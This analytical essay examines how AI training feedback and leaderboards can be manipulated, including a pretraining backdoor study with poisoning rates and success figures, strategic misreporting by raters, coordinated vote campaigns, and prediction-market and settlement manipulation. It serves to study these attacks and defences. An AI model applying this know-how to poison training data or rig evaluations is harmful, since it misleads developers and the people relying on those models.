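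When prompts are assigned at random, dishonest raters lose most of the advantage of targeting a narrow subject, because they can't choose to rate it. Anthropic's raters could choose their subjects because they wrote their own prompts, and so can users who click feedback buttons. This is a reason to worry more about open feedback on obscure subjects than about a few dishonest raters in a large pool.

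### Rewards without human labels

Some training doesn't use human preferences. Software can check a chatbot's solution to a maths problem against a known answer, or run tests on a program it writes. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem, scores each with such a check, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Sanderson and colleagues note that this process uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to poison, provided the developer trains the model on computers it trusts.

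The exemption covers only tasks that software can check. Developers still need another signal for tone, advice, essays and recommendations, where a slant would often be hardest to spot. Training on checkable tasks also doesn't necessarily remove poison from an earlier stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor planted in the text from which a 4-billion-parameter model first learned language. With 0.1 percent of that text poisoned, the attack succeeded 24.2 percent of the time after DPO and still 20 percent after GRPO. With 0.01 percent poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. Each figure comes from a single run.

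## Why raters who disagree may exaggerate

Ordinary raters, not just outside attackers, can distort training data by exaggerating preferences they really hold. Someone who finds a chatbot too blunt may want the next version to be gentler, and can sometimes shift it further by overstating that view than by reporting it honestly.

### Averages reward exaggeration

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6, so their honest scores average 5. If the first rater gives it a 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that rater thinks it deserves. The arithmetic is the same if each rater represents a third of a large pool.

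The median, or middle rating, is 6 in both cases. The first rater is already below it, so going lower does not change it, and going above 6 would not bring it down. A rater who only wants the final score to be close to their own view therefore never gains by misreporting that view.

The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far the minority's ratings are from everyone else's. It would still be 6 if the first rater honestly thought the answer deserved a 0.

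Averaging does take that distance into account, but the majority can exaggerate too. If the first rater gives a 0, the other two can each give a 9 and bring the mean back to 6. Nobody has reported honestly, and the result is the same as the median. The minority keeps some influence if the majority's view is extreme. If the other two think the answer deserves a 9, they can only go up to 10, so the mean is about 6.7, while the median would be 9. A larger minority also keeps some influence. If five of eleven raters want a 3 and the other six want a 6, the mean is about 5.5 when everyone exaggerates. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, found that a minority can keep some influence if it is large or if the majority result is very unfavourable to it.

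### Misreporting in pairwise comparisons

A rater can't exaggerate the strength of a preference in a single pairwise comparison, but can still mislead across several. Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the incentive to do so to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The reward model has to merge different raters' preferences into one score per answer, and it does this much as a Borda count would. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under that rule.

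Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer A to B to C, and the other 48 prefer B to A to C. Under the Borda count, A beats B by 152 points to 148. If five of the 48 pretend to prefer C to A, A falls to 147 and B wins. These five tell the truth about A and B and lie only when choosing between A and C. If all 100 raters had the same preferences, nobody would have a reason to do this.

The trick works if the chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a chatbot that instead chooses between two answers with a probability that depends on the gap between their scores. The paper assumes the chatbot faces the same mix of choices after release as in training. If every rater always picks the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting. By misreporting, the five raters in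 the example would make the chatbot choose B over A more often, but also C over A more often, which would leave them worse off on balance.

Raters again have an incentive to exaggerate if their choices are partly random. A rater with a mild preference for one kind of answer might honestly choose it in 70 percent of comparisons. Acting as if the preference were twice as strong would raise that to about 84 percent and pull the chatbot further towards the rater's taste, and in this model exaggerating more always helps the rater.

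How much a small group can gain therefore depends partly on how hard training pushes the chatbot towards the top-scoring answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if RLHF had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the chatbot would always give the more popular of two answers, even if barely more than half of raters preferred it. A tiny shift in the labels could then take the chatbot from never giving an answer to always giving it. Developers usually apply such a penalty, so real training probably falls between these two cases.

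### What a strategyproof method must give up

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define a training method as strategyproof if, for every rater i and whatever labels the others supply,

E[value to i after honest labels] ≥ E[value to i after false labels]

Here E is the expected value, and "value to i" is how good the finished chatbot is by rater i's true preferences. The definition covers one rater at a time, so it does not by itself rule out gains for a group acting together.

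They show that two research methods for learning from raters who disagree fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's preferences and picks the behaviour with the highest total value. In their example, each rater cares about only one quality of an answer, say thoroughness for rater 1 and warmth for rater 2. Answer A has some of each, while answer B is more thorough but has no warmth.

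| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to rater 1 if that rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 gets answer B by pretending to dislike warmth. Answer B is worth 0.75 to that rater instead of 0.5, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

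Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which one rater among many leads the method to pick an answer that is worth almost nothing to anyone. That rater claims the strongest possible preference for a quality that nobody cares about, and the other raters' preferences are so weak that together they barely match that claim.

Ordinary score voting has the same weakness. In an example from *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018), 98 of 99 voters rate A one point above B on a 100-point scale. The last voter gives A 0 and B 100, so B wins by two points. Giving every voter the same total influence would prevent this, but it would erase real differences in how much people care.

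Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total value. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth nearly 1 to everyone. The shared choice has a total value of almost 10, but a method that follows any one rater picks that rater's favourite, which has a total value of only about 1.

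This worst case is unusual because each rater barely prefers their favourite to the shared second choice. The bound shows that no method can guarantee both honesty and a good result for every possible set of preferences, but a strategyproof method would not necessarily lose nine-tenths of the value with real raters.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. The theorem covers voting rules that pick a single winner without chance, when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, either one particular voter always gets their favourite or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a strategyproof training method beat their bound, it would give a voting rule that the theorem proves impossible. For methods that involve chance, they use a later version of the theorem.

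The theorem does not show how often voters can gain by misreporting, how much they can gain, or whether they would notice. It also does not exclude rules that work on narrower problems, such as a majority vote between two options or a median on a single scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not need the theorem for their claim, because examples like the one with five raters show directly that the Borda count can reward misreporting.

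### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a training method based on the median. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as length or politeness, with a margin of error. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and picks the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates mean a rater may still gain slightly by misreporting. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels would halve it.

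The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features. The developer must know who supplied each label, and each rater must label enough examples to cover the full range of ways the chatbot might behave. The chatbot must also be able to raise or lower each feature without affecting the others.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, that every feature can move freely. If so, the best behaviour depends only on whether each feature's weight is positive or negative. The median weight is positive when most raters' weights are, so taking the median amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature.

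Real answers involve trade-offs, though, since a more thorough answer is usually longer. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, show that trade-offs can bring back the incentive to misreport. In their example, five people divide 100 units of money among three projects. The rule takes the median proposal for each project and scales the results to add up to 100. One person wants a split of 20, 20 and 60, but if everyone is honest, the result is 12.5, 12.5 and 75. That person can get exactly the split they want by proposing 35, 35 and 30 instead.

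Another natural extension, the geometric median, picks the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that it is not strategyproof either in two or more dimensions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that their method approaches the best total value as the numbers of raters and labels grow. They treat the median as close to the mean, which is wrong when opinion is lopsided. If 80 percent of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 20 percent give it +10, the mean is 1.2 and the median is −1, however many raters take part. The method would then reduce a feature whose total value is positive.

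### Who would bother

These results show that raters can have a reason to misreport, but neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Siththaranjan and colleagues observed raters acting on it. Puppe and Rollmann offer indirect evidence from a laboratory experiment in which groups of five voted on how to divide a budget. When the group used the mean, participants tended to make extreme proposals if the best strategy was easy to see, and did so less if it was hard to work out. When the group used the scaled median, more participants voted truthfully, though fewer than the theory predicted. When one participant could have gained by misreporting under the median, nobody worked out how. The median also produced better results for the group overall.

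So people do exaggerate when they can see that it benefits them. But these participants knew the rule, had a stake in the result, and each had a fifth of the votes. Most people who rate AI answers lack at least one of these.

Developers give paid raters instructions but don't have to tell them how their labels are combined. Raters' pay usually depends on whether their work passes checks, and rarely on how the finished chatbot behaves, so they may be more tempted to guess what the developer wants than to exaggerate their own views. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models crowd workers as seeking long-term influence or payment, but this is an assumption rather than an observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) allows for a wider range of labelers, including inattentive and ideologically motivated ones.

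Most paid raters also have little influence. If 2,000 raters each score an answer once, one who gives it a 0 instead of a 3 lowers the mean by 0.0015 points. Raters in smaller pools, such as the 143 people behind Anthropic's 2022 dataset, have more influence.

Volunteers are more likely to care about the result, and if the project is open, they may be able to look up how it uses their labels. But the average OpenAssistant volunteer supplied less than 0.01 percent of the conversations. On a popular product, each ordinary user who clicks feedback buttons has even less influence, but also faces fewer checks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that developers cannot use contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers to control the quality of anonymous users' feedback.

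An organised campaign can meet all three conditions. One member can study the rule and instruct the rest, their shared goal gives them a motive, and there can be enough of them to affect the result. If 200 of those 2,000 raters each gave a 0 instead of a 3, the mean would fall by 0.3 points. Arena's scoring formula is public. Min and colleagues simulated an attack in which votes between other models raise the target indirectly, much as the five raters influenced the result by lying about A and C.

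A developer could keep its rule secret. Conitzer and colleagues accept that people may manipulate less when they do not know the rule or how others will vote, but say it is often impossible to guarantee that they won't know. A campaign would not need to know much anyway, because extreme ratings move any ordinary average further than moderate ones.

### When the outliers are sincere

A rule that limits the influence of a coordinated minority may do the same to people who honestly disagree with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises US students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The low-income minority needs that information badly. Suppose the two groups give these ratings, which are invented:

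| Answer | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With grant information | 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Without it | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The mean favours the answer that mentions the grants, and the median favours the one that leaves them out. Pairwise comparisons would also favour leaving them out, by 80 percent to 20, because they record which answer each user prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the answers' average value from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

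Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same conflict in a strategyproof rule that follows a rater drawn at random. In the worst case, where a small group cares intensely about something the majority mildly opposes, the rule loses almost all the achievable value. The loss was limited in four real datasets, including one of 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers. These people disagreed about which answers were better, but not in the extreme pattern of the worst case. The rule still left some of them worse off than if the chatbot had chosen at random.

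One remedy researchers have studied limits how much the chatbot may harm any one person and gives extra weight to people whose harm would otherwise exceed that limit. This protects a minority as long as its members report honestly. But the extra weight depends on their reports, so a group could try to gain influence by overstating the harm.

Kim and colleagues propose a compromise that gives each group influence roughly in proportion to its size. If a group that makes up a share w of raters misreports its preferences, the chatbot will give that group's favourite answer with probability at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. At the strictest setting, where γ₁ is 1, a fifth of the raters could get their favourite answer at most a fifth of the time. If both numbers were 0.5, the limit for the same group would be 60 percent. The method estimates the groups' sizes from the comparisons,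 without needing to know who belongs to which. A sincere minority would keep some influence under this rule, but a campaign could raise its own limit by adding accounts.

Removing suspicious raters can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels do not express real preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They were removing inconsistent raters rather than coordinated ones, but the result shows how much can depend on whose labels a developer keeps.

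Consistency would not distinguish a campaign from the students who need grants, because 200 coordinated accounts in a pool of 1,000 users could submit exactly the same ratings as 200 low-income students. A rule that uses only the ratings has to treat the two groups alike, so discounting the campaign would also discount the students.

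## When a manipulated price is corrected and when it lasts

A rater risks little by exaggerating, but a trader who pushes a prediction market's price away from the truth has to buy at a bad price. Many economists have concluded that such markets correct themselves, because other traders can profit from the mistake. Experiments show that they often do, but that a false price can last for months when nobody has enough reason to correct it.

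### Why a false price attracts correction

Suppose well-informed traders think an event has a 50 percent chance, so a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth 50 cents to them. A manipulator who wants the event to look more likely buys until the price reaches 55 cents. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, now costs 45 cents but is still worth 50. Traders buy it, which moves both prices back towards 50 cents. This is arbitrage in a loose sense. The traders expect to profit because they believe the price is wrong, but they lose money if the event happens.

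Traders who correct a manipulated price profit at the manipulator's expense. If moving the price from 50 to 55 cents takes 1,000 contracts, the manipulator pays about 52.5 cents each for contracts worth 50 and can expect to lose $25. Traders who bring the price back by buying 1,000 of the opposite contracts pay about 47.5 cents each and can expect to gain the same $25. To hold the price at 55, the manipulator has to keep buying as long as other traders push it back down, which adds to the loss.

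Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, go further and argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They adapt a standard model of trading by the economist Albert Kyle. An informed trader knows something about the contract's value, "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of their orders. In the basic version, the informed trader's expected profit is

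expected profit = ½ × σᵥ × σᵤ

σᵥ measures the uncertainty about the contract's value, and σᵤ measures the amount of noise. If the noise doubles, the informed trader can trade twice as much without being easier to detect. The market maker knows the orders contain more noise, so it moves the price half as far for each one. The price ends up as accurate as before, but the informed trader earns twice as much. If traders can learn more by putting in more effort, the larger profit gives them a reason to do so, and the price becomes more accurate.

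A manipulator's orders are a kind of noise because they carry no information about the event. Hanson and Oprea model a manipulator who wants the price near a target that the other traders can only guess. Those traders discount the push they expect, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. If they expect a push of 4 cents, a real push of 6 cents leaves the price 2 cents too high, and a real push of 2 cents leaves it 2 cents too low. Only the unpredictable part of the push acts as noise and increases the reward for being informed.

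The argument depends on several assumptions. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, so they bet as much as the expected profit justifies. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* adds that the market must use real money and be open to nearly everyone. Traders must also expect manipulation, or they won't discount it. And they must be able to find out more about the event, or the extra reward won't improve accuracy. Even then, the result is about average accuracy, so individual prices can still be wrong.

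### Evidence that prices recover

Colin Camerer published an early field test of price manipulation in 1998. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), he made random bets on particular racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Winning bettors at a racetrack share the betting pool, so a large bet on a horse visibly shortens its odds. The effect of Camerer's bets seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

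Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, which restores the odds even if nobody else reacts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that other bettors did not follow the false signal, but weaker evidence that they would have corrected the odds if the bet had been left in place. Rasooly and Rozzi also point out that races are repeated, so bettors probably agreed on roughly what the odds should be.

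Politicians have often bet on themselves to make their victory look likely. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century. According to a passage quoted in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), almost every attack measurably moved prices, but prices soon returned close to their earlier levels. Hansen and colleagues also found only short-lived effects in markets on the 1999 Berlin state election.

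It is hard to tell why a price fell back after a past attack, because nobody knows how it would have moved without the attack. Traders may have corrected it, or news may have arrived. Rhode and Strumpf avoided part of this problem by placing their own bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 presidential election. But they made only 15 bets, in two related markets, so they could easily have missed a modest lasting effect.

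Laboratory experiments give researchers more control because they know what each contract is worth. In a 2006 experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, an asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to price it correctly. In some sessions, the researchers gave certain traders a reason to push the price up by paying them a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation failed. That fits the theory, since everyone knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go.

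In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested whether manipulators could deceive people who watch a market without trading in it. These observers guessed an asset's value from its price, and some traders earned a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a chosen value. According to Deck and colleagues, these traders tried to move the price but did not make the observers less accurate.

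In both experiments, each manipulator paid for their own losing trades, but successful manipulation benefited all of them, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trades to the others. A coordinated group that shared its costs, or a single rich manipulator, would not have this problem.

### Evidence that distortions last

Deck and colleagues designed an experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders, each with 300 units of experimental money per round, traded an asset worth either 100 or 0. Each received a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. One signal pointing to 100 justifies a price of 67, but six of the eight pointing that way justify a price of 94. If trading combined the signals well, the market price could therefore be much closer to 0 or 100 than any one trader's signal would justify.

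A separate group of forecasters watched the trading and divided their money between the two outcomes. In 16 of the manipulation session's 20 rounds, a manipulator who knew the asset's true value joined the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome, so trading losses did not reduce it.

These manipulators stopped prices from being informative and misled the forecasters. However, they mainly affected completed trades, and an observer could still have learned something from the outstanding offers to buy and sell. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each type, so the experiment shows that a well-funded manipulator who does not mind losing money can succeed, but not how often.

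The best evidence from a working platform is Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, where users create markets and trade in a currency called Mana. At the time, users could not cash out Mana, but they could convert 100 Mana into a $1 donation to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lower it by 5 in another, and left the third alone. The bets contained no information about the events, so a lasting price difference between the groups would be a distortion.

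| Time after the bets | Gap between the raised and lowered groups, in points | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 | 44% |
| 60 days, unresolved markets only | 5.9 | 41% |

Most of the first month's correction came in the first week. Prices become harder to compare as news accumulates, so the 60-day figure is less precise. The 95 percent interval for unresolved markets is about 3.6 to 8.1 points, which leaves little doubt that a distortion remained.

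Earlier researchers might have missed this partly because their experiments were smaller. If Rasooly and Rozzi had moved prices in only 15 markets instead of 556, their margin of error after 30 days would have been about 11 points either way, which is larger than the gap they found.

The markets were also very small. The researchers left out any that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. In a market priced near even odds, $2 buys about four contracts, and someone who restored the price could expect to gain about 10 cents, usable only for charity. The average market had 27 traders and about 25 cents' worth of trading in the previous day. Manifold users compete for rankings, and many run automated trading programs, so they had some other reasons to correct mistakes. Still, the result is mainly evidence about markets where traders earn almost nothing by correcting a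 price.

Besides small rewards, traders' dislike of risk could explain why a manipulated price is only partly corrected. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, this can happen even when every trader notices the new price and responds to it. Traders disagree about the event's chances and dislike risk, so each bets only a limited amount. When a manipulator raises the price, optimists reduce their bets and pessimists increase theirs, which pushes the price back down. But bringing it all the way back would require them to take bigger risks than they want.

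The researchers simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. After a push from 50 to 55 percent, the price moved only 40 percent of the way back. They then varied the conditions one at a time.

| Simulated market | Share of the push eventually corrected |
|---|---|
| 11 traders with widely spread beliefs | 40% |
| 61 traders instead of 11 | 82% |
| All traders believe the chance is 50% | 52% |
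| Beliefs give 40% weight to the current price | 33% |
| Beliefs give 80% weight to the current price | 16% |
| Beliefs simply match the current price | 0% |

More traders help correct a manipulated price because they bring more money to bet against the manipulator. Correction is harder when traders treat the price as evidence, because they partly adopt the manipulator's false estimate. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the price changes they made lasted partly because they were small enough to look plausible. A jump from 50 to 90 percent might have made traders suspicious, but they did not vary the size of the change within the experiment.

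The researchers repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used Sweepcash, a currency users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. This time they moved prices up or down by 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The gap fell from 8 points to 4.6 after six days, a correction of 42 percent. That looks faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, the correction was 51 percent with Mana and 43 percent with Sweepcash.

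Real money therefore did not clearly speed up correction. But the test was small, and the 95 percent interval for the final gap was about 1.8 to 7.5 points. The stakes were still low, and Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025, which prevented a longer follow-up.

Larger cases outside experiments are harder to interpret, because a large purchase looks much the same whether the buyer is a manipulator or is confident and right. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined an apparent attempt to manipulate a market on the 2012 US presidential election. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so the trader may simply have judged the election well.

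Smart and colleagues used a computer simulation to study how much money a large trader would need. They put 100 ordinary traders in a market with one "whale", a very rich trader who never changes their estimate of the event's chances. If the whale has a share ρ of all the money in the market, the price settles where the two sides' orders balance:

(1 − ρ)(true value − price) + ρ(whale's estimate − price) = 0

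Rearranging this gives

price error = ρ × (whale's estimate − true value)

If the true chance is 50 percent and a whale with 5 percent of the money bets as if it were 60, the price moves by only half a point. A whale with 40 percent of the money moves it by 4 points. In the simulations, errors became meaningful only when the whale held about 40 percent or more.

This threshold depends on how extreme the whale's estimate is. By the same formula, a manipulator who traded as if the event were certain could move the price by 5 points with a tenth of the money. But that manipulator would have to commit the whole budget, and the formula assumes that nobody holds any contracts at the start, so it is of little use for estimating how long the push could continue.

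The error lasted longer when ordinary traders were slow to change their minds. Moderate reliance on the market price made little difference to recovery, but when traders relied on it completely, the error faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth. Well-informed traders also earned more when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument implies.

The simulation may make correction look too easy. Its ordinary traders receive new, fairly accurate evidence in every round, so most keep returning to roughly the right estimate. Traders in an obscure Manifold market may get no new evidence for weeks.

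### Changing what the bet pays on

A manipulator who changes only the price loses money when the contract pays according to the truth. But if the manipulator can change the event itself, or the source that decides who gets paid, as with contracts that settle on Arena's leaderboard, the contract pays on the false result and traders who bet on the honest one can lose.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) shows how this can happen with two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a private opinion, and a contract pays the average of their two votes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Alice can trade first, then Bob can, and then both vote.

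If Alice thinks Bob is likely enough to trade, she may raise the price from 0.50 to 0.75. Bob then does best by raising it to 1, and both do best by voting yes regardless of their opinions. Both profit without agreeing to collude. The final price predicts the vote perfectly, but the vote no longer shows what they think. In one example, this collusion occurs whenever Bob has more than about a 5 percent chance of trading. Chakraborty and Das chose two equally powerful voters as a worst case, and their result would not apply to a large election in which each trader has one vote.

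There is strong evidence that people have manipulated the source used to settle real bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Until August 2026, Polymarket took one reading at the start and one at the end from a feed that combined prices from many exchanges. A trader who had bet on a rise could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, lift its price above the starting level and collect on the bet.

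The push does not have to be large, because the median change in Bitcoin's price over five minutes was less than 0.07 percent. The trader may lose money on the Bitcoin purchase but still make a profit overall if the bet is big enough.

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract launched on 12 February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent, relative to the rest of the window. The increase was nearly four times as large when the bet was still close to even, which is when a small push to the price is most likely to change the winner.

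In the close cases, about a quarter of Bitcoin's price move in the final ten seconds then reversed over the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in other cases. A price change caused by news should not reverse like this. But most of the move remained, so some of the late trading may have happened for reasons other than manipulation.

The researchers next looked at the 1,613 windows with the largest final bursts of trading relative to normal activity in the same window. When Polymarket traders had given one side at least a 90 percent chance with ten seconds left and the burst then went against that side, the favourite lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows.

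Of about 243,000 accounts that traded the contract over two months, 821 gained a total of $8.2 million in the windows with large bursts and roughly broke even in the rest. In the windows with large bursts, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

Dai and colleagues identified the 821 accounts by their profits in those windows, so the group would be expected to do well in them. Some traders may have been lucky or unusually quick to react. The trading pattern is better evidence of manipulation because it doesn't depend on how the accounts were chosen. The researchers also considered whether traders were buying Bitcoin to protect against losses on contracts they had sold. Purchases made for that reason should have built up gradually through the window, and little risk would have remained when one side already had a 90 percent chance.

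In this market, Bitcoin's price started to correct within seconds, but the contract had already settled on the earlier reading.

The researchers' model also shows why expected manipulation does not always improve accuracy. As in Hanson and Oprea's model, market makers discount orders they suspect are manipulative. But the number of informed traders is fixed, and the manipulator replaces one who might have traded just before settlement. Nobody can respond to the larger reward by learning more, so the closing price becomes less accurate.

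Two changes to the contract made pushing Bitcoin's price much less useful. The first was a longer window. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same kind of price reading, but late order flow rose by only about 7 percent, with no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price.

A possible explanation comes from the model, in which each ordinary buy order moves the price up one step and each sell order moves it down one step, so a final push matters only if buy and sell orders are nearly balanced. If one order in five comes from an informed trader and the rest are random, the chance of an exact balance is 48 percent after two orders, 20 percent after ten and 12 percent after twenty. The manipulator is therefore less likely to decide the outcome of a longer contract.

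The second change came on 14 August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on prices averaged over 60 seconds. A push that affects only the last ten seconds now moves the closing price a sixth as much. The late bursts largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer helped the less likely side to win.

Dai and colleagues applied the same profit test to the 79 days before the change and found 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the windows with large bursts. In an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000. Accounts chosen for past profits would normally do somewhat worse later, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall just as the bursts disappeared.

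### What makes correction likely

Other traders can correct a manipulated price only if they are paying attention. In Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment, recent trading made the clearest difference to how much of the original 10-point gap remained after a week.

| How the markets differed | Gap in the first group | Gap in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous day, or none | 4.9 | 8.1 |
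| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, or not | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| More traders, or fewer | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| More comments, or fewer | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| More trading in total, or less | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers also did not assign these features at random, so active markets may have recovered faster for some other reason. But all five differences are in the direction the model predicts.

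Markets with a separate forecast on Metaculus recovered by 47 percent in a week, compared with 23 percent for those without one. This supports the idea that traders need a source of information other than the price, since users who could look up a separate forecast had less reason to believe the manipulated one.

The expected return also has to be high enough to justify the wait. In the earlier example, a trader pays an average of 47.5 cents for contracts worth 50, an expected return of about 5 percent. That is attractive if the market settles next week, but over two years a savings account might pay more with no risk. Small errors can therefore last in markets on distant events even when informed traders notice them. Rasooly and Rozzi accept that very long markets may be relatively easy to manipulate, but they excluded questions that would not settle by the end of 2025 because such markets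 are less typical of other platforms. Their results don't show how long a false price would last in these longer markets.

It is less clear whether large markets are safer. They offer bigger profits for correcting mistakes, which should attract informed traders with more money. But moving the price back by 5 points costs more in a large market, and risk-averse traders may be unwilling to spend that much. Traders may also treat an expensive trade as stronger evidence. For these reasons, Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a push of a given size could last longer in large markets, but nobody has run their experiment on the largest platforms.

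Traders also have to correct the price before anyone relies on it. A distortion that lasts a day does little harm to a forecast that people will use next month, but one that lasts ten seconds can decide a five-minute bet. Averaging the price over a longer period helps because the manipulator has to keep it wrong for longer, which gives other traders more time to respond.

Finally, for a manipulated price to be corrected, the manipulator must not be able to change the outcome that the contract pays on. On Manifold, someone who bet against the random bets Rasooly and Rozzi placed to move prices could expect to profit once the real event settled the market. In a five-minute Bitcoin contract, traders on the favoured side with ten seconds left could still lose their money, because a manipulator could move the price of Bitcoin itself before the contract settled.

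## What market evidence does and does not imply for votes and ratings

Traders can profit by correcting a false price, but honest voters usually can't see a false vote on a leaderboard and earn nothing by undoing it. Researchers have avoided casting false votes on live leaderboards, so nobody has measured how long a distortion lasts there. Any conclusion about leaderboards or rater pools is therefore an inference from how they work, with the market experiments as a guide.

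| | Prediction market | Crowd-voted leaderboard | Paid rater pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a participant stake? | Money | A few minutes | Pay and future work, if the developer checks |
| Who profits from correcting an error? | Any trader who bets against it | No voter; rival developers may benefit | No rater |
| Can one person correct more when more certain? | Yes, by betting more | Only by voting in more battles, between models the site picks | No, if the developer assigns the pairs |
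| Does an outside fact settle the matter? | Usually | No | No |
| Do participants see the current result? | Yes | They see the scores, but not which models they are judging | Usually not |

A trader who is sure a price is wrong can bet more, and one rich trader may correct the price alone. An Arena voter gets one vote per battle, however certain they are. The only honest responses for someone who suspected false votes for a model would be to report them and keep voting for the better answer.

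The developer of a model that loses its place has a stronger reason to act. It can complain to Arena, but it can't correct the score itself without casting false votes. In the earlier example, 700 false wins raise a model with 11,000 wins and 9,000 losses by 10.7 points. About 573 false losses would cancel that gain, but the rival developer would have no reason to stop there, because it gains more the further the model falls. A trader, by contrast, stops once the price reaches the trader's own estimate, because further bets would lose money.

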